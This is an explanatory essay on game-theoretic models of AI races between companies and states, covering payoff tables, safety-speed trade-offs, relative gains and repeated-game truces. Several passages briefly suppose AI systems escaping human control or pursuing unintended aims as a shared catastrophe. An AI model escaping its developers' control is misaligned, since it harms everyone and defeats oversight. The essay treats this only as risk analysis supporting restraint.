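# When Zero-Sum Strategies Are Rational for AI Developers and States

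## What a zero-sum strategy is and when it counts as rational

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the payoffs always add up to the same total. In noughts and crosses, for example, any move that brings one player nearer to winning brings the opponent nearer to losing. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many people in government and industry now speak of artificial intelligence as a race that one country or company will win at the expense of the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title includes "Winning the Race". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.

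Few real rivalries are zero-sum. Two firms can both profit from a growing market, and two states can both lose a war. A zero-sum, or win-lose, strategy seeks advantage by leaving the rival worse off, whether or not the situation is really zero-sum. Harming a rival always helps the actor in a true zero-sum game, but in any other game it can leave the actor worse off too.

In AI, the conduct in question takes several forms:

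- Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety in exchange for speed.
- Denying inputs means keeping from the rival what it needs, such as advanced chips. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point to the export controls and investment restrictions of successive US administrations.
- Secrecy stops competitors from copying research ideas. It also hides the work from the public.
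- Sabotage ranges from covert interference to open cyberattacks on a rival's project.
- A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It could be a missile strike on a data centre, or a war.

The temptation to attack is greatest when AI is expected to provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the danger grows if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its lead that way.

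### One payoff table and the games it contains

The simplest models reduce all this conduct to one choice, to race or to show restraint, and assume that the actors are rational. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition, in which a rational state plays the strategy that best serves its preferences, given what it expects others to do. The paper takes those preferences to concern mainly survival, prosperity and position in the international system. Rationality in this sense requires an actor to rank the possible outcomes, work out which actions lead to them and choose accordingly, but it sets no standard for the aims themselves.

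The table below gives the payoffs for two rivals, with the actor's own payoff first in each cell.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Actor races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these same numbers for a race to AGI, and they warn that only the order of the numbers carries meaning.

An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by its rival. In this table, racing is the best reply whether the rival shows restraint (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that is the best reply to everything the rival might do. Mutual racing is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both sides would prefer mutual restraint, which gives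 each of them 3, to mutual racing, which gives each of them 1. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is not zero-sum, because the two payoffs add up to 6, 4 or 2 depending on what the rivals do.

Promising restraint does not solve the problem, because each side still does better by breaking its promise. Game theorists call such unenforceable promises "cheap talk". Taking turns does not help either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows by reasoning backwards from the last move. The second mover would respond to restraint by racing, so the first mover, who can foresee this, races too.

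If the lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is still the best reply to racing, but restraint becomes the best reply to restraint because it yields 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria. This is a trust game, which other writers call a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though each could leave to catch a hare alone. With these payoffs, an actor should show restraint if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The actors can now reach mutual restraint by moving in turn, because a rival that has seen restraint has no reason to race.

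Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the lone racer's payoff only to 3, because they doubt that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its work before then. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but with a payoff of 3, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on a claim outside the payoff table, that an actor's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

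The two remaining games are chicken and deadlock. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome, so each side wants to race if the other gives way and to give way if the other races. Changing the 1s in the table to −1 produces this game. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no bargain is possible.

Theorists give deadlock little attention because its result is so obvious, but outsiders can easily mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider deadlock first whenever one sees conflict, before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Two countries may be racing because they failed to secure a restraint that both wanted, or because one of them never wanted it.

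### Relative gains and shared catastrophe

An absolute gain is the benefit an actor receives. A relative gain is the amount by which that benefit exceeds its rival's, and *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) describes relative gains as zero-sum. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states pursue absolute or relative gains. Neoliberal institutionalists emphasise absolute gains and the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists emphasise relative gains and the prospects for conflict. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* offers a reformulation that treats the concern for relative gains as something to explain instead of an assumed, fixed preference.

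Suppose each side in the trust game values only its lead, meaning its own payoff minus the other's. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 to each side, and mutual racing is worth 1 − 1 = 0. If only one side races, it gets 2 and its rival gets −2. The two sides' values sum to zero in every outcome, and racing dominates because it yields 2 instead of 0 against a restrained rival and 0 instead of −2 against a racing one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that the same subtraction turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one.

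If an actor cares about the gap only somewhat, we can model it as counting its own payoff in full and subtracting a fraction *w* of its rival's. Mutual restraint in the trust game is then worth 3 − 3*w* and racing alone is worth 2, so racing dominates only if *w* is greater than one third. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *w* is between one third and one, and remains a trust game when *w* is below one third. This fits Snidal's more general argument in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Snidal accepts that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but finds that it matters much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

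Some actors may also race without caring about the gap, because they apply a rule that suits zero-sum games. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the trust game the worst result of racing is 1 and the worst result of restraint is 0, so maximin recommends racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) objects that the rule makes sense against an opponent trying to minimise the player's score, whereas a rival in a trust game may be happy to see the player do well. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply that such rules do not always hurt those who use them. They construct games in which two maximin players both do better than they would at any Nash equilibrium. That result survives small changes in the payoffs only if at least one player has three or more options, so it gives no general support to maximin in a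 two-by-two choice between racing and restraint. In the trust game above, two maximin players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

A shared catastrophe is a disaster, such as loss of control over AI, that harms every actor no matter who caused it. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a public cost that can exceed the value of winning. Abraham and colleagues subtract the same cost from both countries' payoffs if either one accelerates. An actor that valued only its lead would be indifferent to this cost, because equal losses leave the lead unchanged. No government is likely to be indifferent to its own destruction, so a purely zero-sum model is probably wrong for any race that carries such a risk.

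If each side values its survival as well as its lead, the danger from racing can be represented by subtracting 3 from both sides' payoffs in the zero-sum version of the trust game whenever anyone races. Mutual restraint still gives each side 0, but a lone racer now gets −1 and its rival −5, and mutual racing gives each −3. The payoffs no longer add up to a constant total, so the game is not zero-sum, and restraint is again the best reply to restraint. If the loss is only 1, the game is still not zero-sum, but a lone racer gets 1 and racing still dominates. A shared danger therefore always makes the game non-zero-sum, but it removes the incentive to race only if the loss is large enough relative to the gain from racing alone.

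### How firms differ from states

AI companies compete under governments that can change their payoffs. A firm can enforce a contract in court. If it sabotages a competitor's data centre or steals its models, it faces prosecution and claims for damages. A regulator can require the same safety tests of every company in its jurisdiction, so that no domestic competitor gains by skipping them, and liability law can make a firm pay for harm it causes. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 for racing cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves each player with −1 if both race. Any penalty above 1 makes restraint the dominant strategy.

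These laws have limits. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Competition law restrains a dominant firm from shutting out its rivals, but under the same law, competitors that agree to slow down together can be charged with forming a cartel, so they may need a government to permit or order the slowdown.

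States have no such authority above them. According to Oye, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because they cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to anyone else, and fear of a broken promise can prevent cooperation that would leave everyone better off. Oye also stresses that governments often bind themselves to agreements anyway. But without an outside enforcer, any penalty has to come from the other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows a state whether its rival is complying, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. They find few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to govern AGI, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

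The distinction between firms and states is less clear in practice. An American and a Chinese company have no common regulator, so competition between them can resemble competition between their governments. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country guides its firms' choices, which simplifies their model but leaves out cases where a company influences its government's choices. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a nation is not a single rational actor. A ruling party facing an election may prefer a short-term policy that harms the country in the long run.

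### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a strategy is rational depends on what the actor believes. Whether those beliefs are true and whether the result is good for everyone are separate questions. People arguing about AI races often answer one of these three questions and treat the others as settled.

If a government in the trust game is certain its rival will race, racing is its best reply and therefore rational, even if the government is mistaken and the rival intended restraint. The reference article *Game Theory* also separates choices from beliefs in its definition of a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player's action to be optimal given its beliefs and those beliefs to be correct. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, at least one player has chosen badly or misread the situation.

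An equilibrium can also rest on false beliefs. If two governments each wrongly think the other is determined to race, both will race and receive 1 each instead of 3. Each correctly predicts what the other will do but misjudges what the other wants. To an observer, they would look the same as two governments in a prisoner's dilemma, who also receive 1 each but understand each other perfectly.

The table includes payoffs only for the two rivals. It leaves out citizens, other countries and later generations, although a shared catastrophe would harm them too. An agreement that gives both rivals their best joint outcome could still leave these groups worse off, for instance if two leading states restrained each other and then jointly used their position against other countries.

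## One-shot models: how the prize and the risk decide whether racing pays

In a one-shot model, each actor chooses once, without seeing what the other chooses. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so these models leave out a great deal. They are useful because they reduce the decision to a direct comparison between what an actor gains by finishing first and how much danger it adds by hurrying.

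### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

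Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which is the safest of the cases in the paper. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε whenever the team wins, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ = 1 it comes to the following:

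| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 50% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 80% |

More enmity between teams gives them more reason to cut corners, because it makes winning worth more. Adding teams has the same effect, because each team is then less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates. A higher μ gives teams less reason to cut corners, because winning then depends more on skill and less on taking risks. As μ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions.

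Adding competitors can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the danger from extra competition.

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this version. In the model, zero precautions make disaster certain and no team can stay out, so the percentages are not forecasts.

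*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing the contest reduces a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster reduces it by 1, where *e* is always less than 1.

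In the model, making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk from 21% to 19% therefore makes the leader deploy, which makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements always reduce the total risk only once the risk per attempt is so low that both states deploy everything anyway. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

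Stafford and colleagues' other main result qualifies the claim that close races are the most dangerous. A laggard waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing, but it gambles if it dreads losing and its technology is good enough to win. They compare this second laggard to a runner just close enough to the leaders to win by taking a short cut. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the risk would fall. They note that third countries might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but suggest that reducing enmity may be better. Lower enmity never increases the danger in their model, whereas the effect of most other changes depends on the circumstances.

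### When the prize outweighs the shared cost

Neither model isolates the choice between racing and restraint. Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, do so with four numbers:

- *A* is the value of developing AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second, for instance by adopting the winner's technology.
- *x* is the probability that a restrained country still finishes first against a racing one. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
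- *c* is the expected cost of a shared catastrophe, which both countries bear if either of them races.

Exactly one country finishes first, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. Restraint here means developing AGI at a normal pace with normal precautions, not stopping. The table shows the actor's expected payoffs for *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3.

| Actor | Rival | Expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 25 |
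|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Restraint | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| Restraint | Races | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Races | Races | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 35 |

Subtracting the first payoff from the second shows that racing against a restrained rival pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the value of the extra chance of coming first, which here is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 10, which is below that value, and a trust game if the cost is 25, which is above it.

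In this model, only the shared cost of the danger gives the two countries a common interest. Without it, their payoffs would add up to *A* + *B* whatever they did, so the race would be strictly zero-sum and racing would always be the right choice.

Because *c* is an expected cost, it combines the size of a catastrophe with its probability. If racing adds a 15% risk, a catastrophe has to cost more than about 107, slightly more than the whole value of coming first, before restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. If racing adds only 1%, the catastrophe has to cost more than 1,600. (In some models that unfold over time, a larger catastrophe does not deter racing at all.)

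Even in the trust game, an actor needs some confidence that its rival will show restraint. Compared with racing, restraint leaves the actor *c* − 16 better off if the rival is also restrained and 16 worse off if the rival races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival is restrained is above 16/*c*, which is 64% when the cost *c* is 25 and 10% when it is 160.

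Against a rival that races, however, racing is better by 16 whatever the value of *c*, because *c* appears in both payoffs and cancels out. The model assumes that once one country races, both face the full danger, whatever the other country does. In the model, therefore, convincing a state that AGI was more dangerous would not deter it from answering a race with a race. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds no danger among the limits of their model and say that changing it would change the game.

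Suppose that the second racer adds a further cost, *d*. Racing against a racer then pays only if *d* is below 16, and four games are possible:

| | Second racer adds less than 16 | Second racer adds more than 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer costs less than 16** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer costs more than 16** | Trust game | Restraint is dominant |

Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because their version requires, for example, that going slower makes a country more likely to finish first. Chicken can arise without such odd assumptions if a second racer adds its own danger. When *c* is 10 and *d* is 20, a country gets 66 by racing alone, but against a racing rival it gets 34 by holding back and only 30 by racing too.

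How much a second racer adds to the risk depends on where the danger comes from. If two projects each carry an independent 15% risk of the same catastrophe, the combined risk is about 28%, so the second adds nearly as much as the first. If the danger comes only from whichever system is finished first, a second racer adds risk mainly by making a careful winner less likely.

The same reasoning applies to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. That result follows from starting with a prisoner's dilemma. The analysis becomes more informative when Root adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend),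 and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two countries are equally capable. Their states compete to build artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work, and each either races or pauses. Four variables describe the contest:

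- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of a safe win;
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build such a system.

A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state that wins has none. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a state that pauses while its rival races can still win and prevent the catastrophe. This makes a large difference to the result, because in the RAND model pausing against a racer has no effect on the risk.

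The model has four outcomes, depending on the variables. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following ranges for the harm from losing control, if the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is feasible. In the column for unequal rivals, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

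| Outcome | Equal rivals | Unequal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader accepts this because it still has a 62% chance of winning safely, whereas racing would add a 15% risk of catastrophe to a contest it would probably win anyway. The probability of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A government that pauses while its weaker rival races may therefore be making the best choice available rather than a naive one.

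A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Between equal rivals, when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible has a similar effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the contest.

The word "pause" is misleading here, though, because when both states pause in this model, one still wins and collects the full benefit of a safe superintelligence. This resembles slow development with perfect precautions more than a moratorium. The model would favour restraint less if it included the delayed benefits of a real moratorium or the risk that real precautions would leave.

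### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate for outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control on surveys of researchers, though they acknowledge significant uncertainty in these studies. They report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to the most severe disasters. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a combined 31% probability of "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes.

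None of these numbers yields 15%. The 38% to 51.4% is a share of people, not a probability of disaster, and it implies that roughly half or more of the respondents put the risk below 10%. The 31% covers outcomes much milder than a permanent loss of control. A more serious problem is that the survey answers describe how AI will turn out overall, on whatever course the respondent expects, while the model requires an estimate of how much risk a state adds by racing instead of pausing. A respondent could put the overall risk at 20% and believe that a pause would remove nearly all of it or hardly any.

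If the risk is 5% rather than 15%, a mutual pause between equal rivals is stable only when the cost of losing control is about 2.9 times the value of a safe win, up from 1.6 times. The 2.9 figure depends on the formulas' assumption that a racer who takes less risk also gains less speed. If a 5% risk gave as much speed as the 15% risk does, the cost would have to reach 6.8. Someone who counts human extinction as hundreds of times worse than losing a geopolitical contest will support a pause at any of these values, while a government that regards defeat by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction will race at all of them. The difference between 5% and 15% matters for governments in between. For example, one that puts the cost of losing control at twice the value of a safe win would keep to a mutual pause with an equal rival at 15% but not at 5%.

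Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly recognise the danger. Their evidence includes the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This shows that concern has spread, but not how bad any government thinks losing control would be compared with losing the race. That comparison determines which of the four outcomes results.

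### How large the prize is

Many arguments for racing assume that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the RAND example, this means that *A* − *B*, the gap between first and second place, is large. If the gap doubled from 80 to 160, the gain from racing alone would rise from 16 to 32, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma even with a shared loss of 25. If the second country could adopt the technology quickly, raising *B* to 60, the gain would fall to 8, and a shared loss of 10 would be enough to produce a trust game.

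Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a very large prize in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI might soon automate AI research and improve so quickly that a developer with a lead of a few months would have systems far superior to its rivals' roughly human-level ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Whoever held it could destroy a rival's forces without suffering serious losses.

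In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes that last step. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy nearly all of a nuclear power's weapons at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver warheads by other means. Fearon also doubts that AGI could provide a perfect defence against retaliation. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

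If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller for the United States and China, the countries most often described as racing, because nuclear deterrence means each could survive coming second. The prize may not be smaller for countries without nuclear weapons, which lack that protection against the winner. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't help a company that fears losing its market.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question an earlier step in the argument, whether anyone could get far enough ahead. They point to arguments that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's outputs. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop the most determined state hackers. Work by Jeffrey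 Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies also suggests that inventions turn into military dominance slowly, because armies need large numbers of weapons as well as good designs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a fast enough acceleration in AI research could overcome some of these obstacles. They answer that faster progress also makes humans more likely to lose control of the systems, and a government that has lost control of its AI holds no advantage. They do not regard these arguments as conclusive, and claim only that a decisive advantage is less likely than its proponents suppose.

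Belief in a prize can lead to conflict even if the prize does not exist. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt an attack whether or not such a strike is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that some governments might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to their country's survival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) conclude that an all-out race for a lasting first-mover advantage would endanger the United States itself. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient instead.

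### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the prize is large. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. They argue that the same assumptions that are supposed to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous.

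Rivals would see the leader's project as a threat to their existence and have good reason to attack or infiltrate it. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project, or expected to win. But rivals that had not noticed the importance of superintelligence would give the leader no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips and staff. And rivals that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

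These assumptions also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump would leave developers the least time to adapt their methods of control, and a system that escaped would by assumption be stronger than any army.

Finally, a system that could overpower foreign armies could do the same at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of it could end the liberal democracy that an American project was meant to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which might tempt some nuclear powers to delegate launch decisions to machines.

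Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The listed dangers are more convincing than the inference drawn from them. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes a race more harmful, but it also makes winning more valuable. The race is a trust game only if the harm exceeds the gain from racing alone, and showing that both are enormous does not settle which is larger. Assigning mutual restraint a payoff of 10 assumes that the harm is larger. The dangers also fall on different people, and a leader who expected to control the superintelligence might count the concentration of power as a benefit.

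Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing remains rational. Suppose the United States believes its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The risk of the worst outcome is then 10% if it races and 20% if it holds back, so a state that cares only about its survival races.

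This result would reverse if American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. It could also reverse if lost control were worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, restraint would bring a 2% risk of lost control and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. Racing would still be right if lost control were twice as bad as dominance, but not if it were three times as bad.

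A common argument for racing is that researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this addresses only one of several dangers. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help a small group seize power, provoke a preventive war, or gradually take over so many decisions that people no longer governed themselves. Laws and treaties also take time, however advanced the technology is.

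They argue that racing undermines even technical safety, which is supposed to justify it. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A test that reveals a dangerous system is also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

This argument supports a stronger conclusion than their payoff tables do. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and that change alone leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. But they deduct nothing for the same dangers from the lone racer's payoff of 3, although the lone racer is cutting corners too. If they took one more point off that payoff, restraint would be strictly better against a restrained rival, and the game would be a trust game.

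Supporters of racing reply that the rival will not stop. Roussel and colleagues cite an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that rejected a moratorium on superintelligence because it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The article noted that shortly after prominent scientists called for a prohibition, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. In most of the games above, racing is the best reply to a rival that is determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they deny that such certainty is realistic and argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

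Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments could then misjudge each other. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Kreps's argument concerns the risk of war between states, and is no reason to expect a hurried system to be easier to control. Competitors under pressure may also be unwilling to race openly.

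Another argument for racing is that a country with a large lead can slow down for safety before the most dangerous step, which it could not do in a close race. The models give this some support. When capabilities are public, the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues takes more precautions the larger its lead, and a strong leader in the model of Roussel and colleagues may pause even while the laggard races. But the leader has to race to build its lead, and it accepts the danger of racing until then. It also has to slow down once it is ahead, just when a capable laggard that fears losing has the most reason to gamble or attack.

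## Models over time: pre-emption, pacing and repeated choice

A country that chooses only once cannot reward its rival for restraint or punish it for racing. If rivals choose repeatedly and see each other's choices, each has to consider how the other will respond. The threat of retaliation can keep both restrained in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. But if one side can win outright by acting first, having time to act may only make each side rush to move before the other.

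### Restraint backed by a threat

Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. If both know which round is the last, they race in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, patient players can restrain each other by threatening to race later.

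Abraham and colleagues adapt this idea to AGI, which arrives only once and ends the game. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which happens with probability *p*, the countries collect an interim return on the AI they have built so far. Each gets *C* if both are restrained and *D* if both race, while a country that races alone gets *F*. If AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model.

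Each country then adopts a "grim trigger": it shows restraint until the other races, and races forever after that. Restraint holds if

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p* × (*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the truce. It consists of the shared harm from the danger, *c*, and the difference in interim returns over the *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds that pass on average before AGI arrives. The right side is what the country gains from the single round in which it races alone.

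In the earlier example, the gain from racing alone was 16 and the shared cost was 10, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. If all the interim returns are equal, the condition becomes 10 > 16 × (1 − *p*), so restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. The cheater has a head start for only one round. If AGI arrives after that round, both countries will be racing and the cheater will bear the full cost.

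When AGI is far off, interim returns matter most. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, and that mutual racing earns each country just 1 more per round than mutual restraint. Over the average of 19 rounds before AGI, each country would give up 19 in returns under the truce to avoid a loss of 10, so the truce fails. A distant AGI therefore favours restraint only if racing is not profitable in the meantime. That condition is doubtful for companies that earn money from every new model, though racing also raises their costs.

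The model includes racing's effect on who gets AGI first but leaves out its effect on how soon AGI arrives, because *p* is the same whatever the countries do. Abraham and colleagues stress that the threat also depends on each country noticing when the other starts to race.

### Near and distant goals

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also find that the distance to the goal matters. They use evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best reply. In their model, some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy what their competitor did in the previous round.

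Skipping precautions saves money and makes a developer 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it may cause a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers share a market income of 4 per round, and the winner of the race gets a prize of 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, which outweighs the market income, and unsafe development takes over the population even if it carries a 60% risk of a setback. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the safe and conditionally safe developers take over.

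In short races, developers are collectively better off being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, imitation leads developers to be unsafe even though they would collectively be better off being safe.

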